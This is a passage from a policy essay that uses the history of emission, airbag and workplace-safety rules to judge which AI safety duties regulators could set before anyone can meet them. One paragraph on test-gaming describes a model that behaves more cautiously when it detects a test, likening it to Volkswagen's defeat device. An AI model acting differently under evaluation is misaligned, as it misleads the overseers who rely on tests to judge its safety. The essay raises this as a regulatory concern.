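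Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, compare the emission rules with a safety rule the same industry faced in the same years. Regulators ordered front-seat protection that worked without any action by the driver, which in practice meant airbags, by July 1973, but manufacturers did not have to begin phasing it in until their 1987 models. According to Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, how regulators implement such a rule strongly affects the result. They had earlier stressed that the safety agency could postpone its own deadline, while EPA needed an act of Congress for long delays, so resisting EPA was less promising. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation takes the technology for granted, since airbags also needed close work between car makers and their suppliers. Both may be true, but a legislature has far more control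 over who can grant a delay than over how closely firms work together.

### California's electric cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board required the largest car makers to offer zero-emission vehicles, which in practice meant battery-powered cars. These had to make up 2% of each company's California production from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. In March 1996 the board removed the requirements for 1998 to 2002 and kept the one for 2003. By October 2001, according to WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001), it had cut the 2003 figure to 2%.

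CARB's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* explains why the board retreated in 1996. A panel of four battery experts had concluded that advanced batteries would reach the market in 2000 or 2001. Until then, most electric cars would use lead-acid batteries. One commenter said General Motors' electric car had a range of 60 to 70 miles and would need a new $2,000 battery every two or three years. The board feared that disappointed buyers would "poison" the market for later cars.

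The manufacturers had told the board in confidence that they could build more than 14,000 electric cars a year from 1998. The board estimated that the 5% requirement would mean about 50,000 cars, so the first target of 2% would have meant roughly 20,000. The factories could apparently have met about 70% of that. When a commenter asked why the board was repealing the requirements for the early years instead of softening them, the board gave reasons to do with customers and batteries, not factory capacity.

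In return, seven manufacturers signed binding agreements to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide, making up for the lost pollution cuts, and up to 3,750 electric cars with advanced batteries, according to CARB's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*. *Will California's second zero-emissions car mandate avoid the failures of the first?* (2022), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, is far less charitable, blaming a disinformation campaign and officials who lacked fortitude. Commenters made similar accusations against the car and oil industries in 1996. Lobbying and weak batteries may both have mattered, and the board's documents cannot show how much each did.

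Several differences help explain why the converter survived and the early electric car did not.

- Nobody chose a car for its converter. Every new car had one, whereas the electric car had to win buyers from petrol cars on the same forecourt.
- EPA could set an interim limit between the old standard and the new one. A car either has zero emissions or does not, so CARB could only lower the number of cars, and it lowered it to none.
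- The board reviewed its own rule every two years, as Collantes, in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, describes. Each review gave manufacturers another chance to argue for relief.
- At least one test car had met the 1975 limits when it was fairly new, but affordable long-range batteries were still years away.

The mandate had some success. The board said that its 1990 rule had led to significant technical advances, and according to CARB (2026), General Motors began leasing electric cars in 1996 and Honda in 1997.

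Buyers' reactions also matter for AI rules. Customers hardly notice a watermark, just as they hardly notice a catalytic converter, though some have said they would use a watermarked product less. A filter that blocks biologists' questions is more like an early electric car, because the customers it annoys will look for a product without it. A rule that requires strict filters therefore needs to cover the products those customers could switch to.

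### How much demonstration courts have required

A legislature that writes a numerical limit into a statute usually does not have to prove in court that anyone can meet it. The judges in *International Harvester* treated the 1976 limits as "an absolute judgment of Congress". Courts examine feasibility mainly when a legislature tells an agency to set the standard, and how much evidence the agency needs depends on the wording of that instruction.

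The Clean Air Act requires EPA to base its limits for new power plants and factories on an emission control system that has been "adequately demonstrated". In *Essex Chem. Corp. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit described such a system as "reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient" and not "exorbitantly costly". EPA can set a limit that the industry does not yet routinely meet, but it cannot base the limit on theory or experiment alone.

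One plant's success counts for a good deal under this test if the agency explains why others can repeat it. When cement makers argued that no one had adequately shown that they could meet EPA's limits, the D.C. Circuit sent the limits back for a better explanation. It upheld them in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975) after EPA reconsidered and clarified its reasons. Results from pilot plants count for less. EPA used pilot and laboratory data to set waste-water limits for pesticide makers, but according to the First Circuit's 1979 opinion, it also used data on the treatment of actual waste.

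Under workplace safety law, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must set limits on toxic substances that protect workers "to the extent feasible". In a 1981 case on cotton dust, the Supreme Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done". A year earlier, the D.C. Circuit had split the feasibility test into two parts in *United Steelworkers v. Marshall*, a case about lead.

- Technological feasibility: OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can develop and install controls that meet the limit in most of its operations.
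- Economic feasibility: OSHA must estimate the costs and show that they will probably not threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. Some weak firms may fail.

OSHA can therefore also require industry to develop new technology. Courts have accepted a limit as feasible when only the most advanced plants had met it, and only in some operations some of the time. In 1974 OSHA cut the limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, to one part per million after workers died of liver cancer. Manufacturers called the limit infeasible, but a court upheld it in 1975, and most of the industry was complying within about two years.

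For AI rules, the result of the "typical firm" test would depend on how the law defined the industry. If the industry included only the few companies that train frontier models, the watermarks of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would be strong evidence that a typical firm could comply. They would be much weaker evidence if the industry also included everyone who sells a product built on someone else's model.

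These tests leave agencies a lot of discretion. In 2024 EPA based limits for some power plants on capturing 90% of their carbon dioxide, citing a coal unit in Saskatchewan that had been capturing carbon for years. In September 2026, under a new administration, it repealed those limits. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026), EPA now held that 90% capture was not adequately demonstrated and cost too much, and that pipelines and storage would probably not be ready by 2032. The environmental groups CATF and NRDC (2025) had already argued that the 2024 finding was correct and that EPA was unlawfully changing the test. Opponents sued within hours of the repeal's publication. A legislature that wants a demonstration to bind a future regulator has to define what counts as one, such as a full year of operation at one commercial plant.

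### Six designs for an AI duty

| Design | Who has to deal with feasibility | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard with a date | The legislature, which takes the risk | The date may slip | Illinois's outside audits from 2028 |
| "As far as technically feasible" | The firm, then the regulator who disputes its answer | A firm gains little by discovering that more is possible | The EU marking duty |
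| Best available technology | The regulator, who points to a working example | Inventors may only raise their own obligations | A duty to use the best published watermark detector (hypothetical) |
| Waiver | The firm that applies | A late waiver punishes whoever prepared | A one-year suspension of a detection standard (hypothetical) |
| Review clause | Officials, at fixed intervals | Firms may wait for the next review | Yearly advice on updating SB 53's definitions |
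| Liability | A court, after the harm | The firm may be unable to pay | SB 1047's duty of reasonable care |

The EU marking duty is a mild case of technology forcing, since it set a deadline but no numerical target. Rules based on the best available technology often do little to force new technology. Lee and colleagues explain that a firm that pays for better technology usually earns nothing from exceeding the standard. But the effect depends on how strict the regulator makes the standard. Equitable Growth (2016) credits the "best available" rules of 1977 with spurring commercially viable scrubbers, which remove around 90% of the sulphur from a power plant's exhaust gas.

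Waivers work better if they are early, public and costly to the firms that need them. Since 1977, the Clean Air Act has let makers of heavy engines miss some standards if they pay a penalty designed to remove the cost advantage of not complying. CARB instead rewarded early compliance, giving extra credits for electric cars built before 2003. An AI law could do either, for example by making a firm that gets a waiver pay what its competitors spend on compliance.

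With liability, the legislature doesn't have to choose a measure, but developers have too little incentive to prevent the largest harms. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most its assets, so its expected loss is $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk, even though society would gain from spending up to a hundred times as much.

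### The case for forcing, and the case against

Firms seldom invest in what they can avoid. In 1967 the US health secretary told senators that emission technology had "tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. Two years later the Justice Department accused the four largest car makers of conspiring to delay emission controls, and they settled. Lee and colleagues also cite aerosol makers, who developed cheaper propellants and pumps after a ban on ozone-damaging chemicals. OpenAI's long delay over its text watermark fits the pattern of firms putting off what they can avoid. Requirements also create a market for outside suppliers. A start-up that builds secure audit software has few customers until firms are required to buy audits.

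These examples are famous partly because they worked. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* reports that under the same statute, standards also went unmet, deadlines moved back and court disputes severely hampered enforcement.

A short deadline can also lock in the wrong solution. Congress hoped the 1970 law would push car makers to study new kinds of engine. They had only a few years to comply, so they put most of their effort into converters, which clean the exhaust of an engine that many experts thought inherently dirty. An AI rule with a close deadline would probably favour filters added to a finished model over research on models that need less filtering. A law that requires a result rather than a method reduces this danger, but not if the deadline leaves time for only one method.

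Firms may also pass the test without serving the requirement's purpose. EPA assumed that drivers would maintain their cars as carefully as the test fleet was maintained, and the judges doubted that people would pay for this just to reduce emissions. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls only during them. An AI developer could switch off its production speed-ups before a watermark test. A model that behaved more cautiously when it detected a test would cause the same problem without anyone at the company intending it.

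The hardest objection for AI is that nobody can measure "safe". The EPA could estimate how a limit in grams per mile would affect the health of people breathing the air. No comparable calculation connects a model's score on a weapons test to the number of people the model might harm, so a legislature that chose a passing score would be guessing. A badly chosen score could be worse than no requirement if firms then trained their models to pass that test and neglected other dangers.

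### Which AI duties could bear it

Regulators can reasonably set a safety requirement before anyone has met it if an outsider can measure compliance, somebody has come close to the target, and missing the target would not do more damage than waiting to set the requirement.

| Duty | Possible target | Best result so far | Suitable for forcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark text | Share of unedited 200-token answers detected with production speed-ups on, at 0.1% false alarms | 89%, in Meta's own test | Yes, with separate targets for mathematics and code |
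| Search agents' records for break-ins | Share of planted violations found within a week | No published figure | Yes, after a trial to choose the number |
| Let auditors test a model's internals without copying it | A completed audit that a hostile team cannot use to extract the weights | Trials with ordinary queries only | Yes, with a waiver |
| Count the operations a chip performs | Error rate when the owner tampers with the counter | Development estimated at 18 months to four years | Yes, with a distant date |
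| Filter requests for help with weapons | Hours of expert attack withstood, and share of harmless requests refused | One serious vulnerability in about 1,736 hours | Partly, with yearly retests because attackers adapt |
| Make safeguards survive retraining | Cost of restoring the removed ability | Withstood about $100 of computing | Not yet as a condition of release |
| Avoid unreasonable risk of catastrophe | None agreed | None | No |

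A target pushes firms to develop new technology only if it exceeds what they already do. Requiring them to detect 95% of marked text within two years would exceed current practice. The target looks attainable, since a better detector alone raised textGrain's detection rate above 95% with the speed-up off. In 1970, Congress could not count on a result so close to its target.

Safeguards in open-weight models are more like the electric car of 1990. A developer that could not meet a strict limit would have to keep its weights private, so the rule might end open releases before it produced better safeguards. To avoid this, a legislature could set a research target and pay independent teams to attack the safeguards developers submitted. It could make the target binding once two unrelated methods had met it, much as California did with exhaust devices.

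For the duty to avoid catastrophe, a legislature can require measurement first. It could make the largest developers fund tests that they do not control, set a date for an independent body to report which scores predict real harm, and rely on disclosure and liability until then. Congress did something similar in 1970, when it set a deadline for car makers and ordered the National Academy of Sciences to study in the meantime whether they could meet it.
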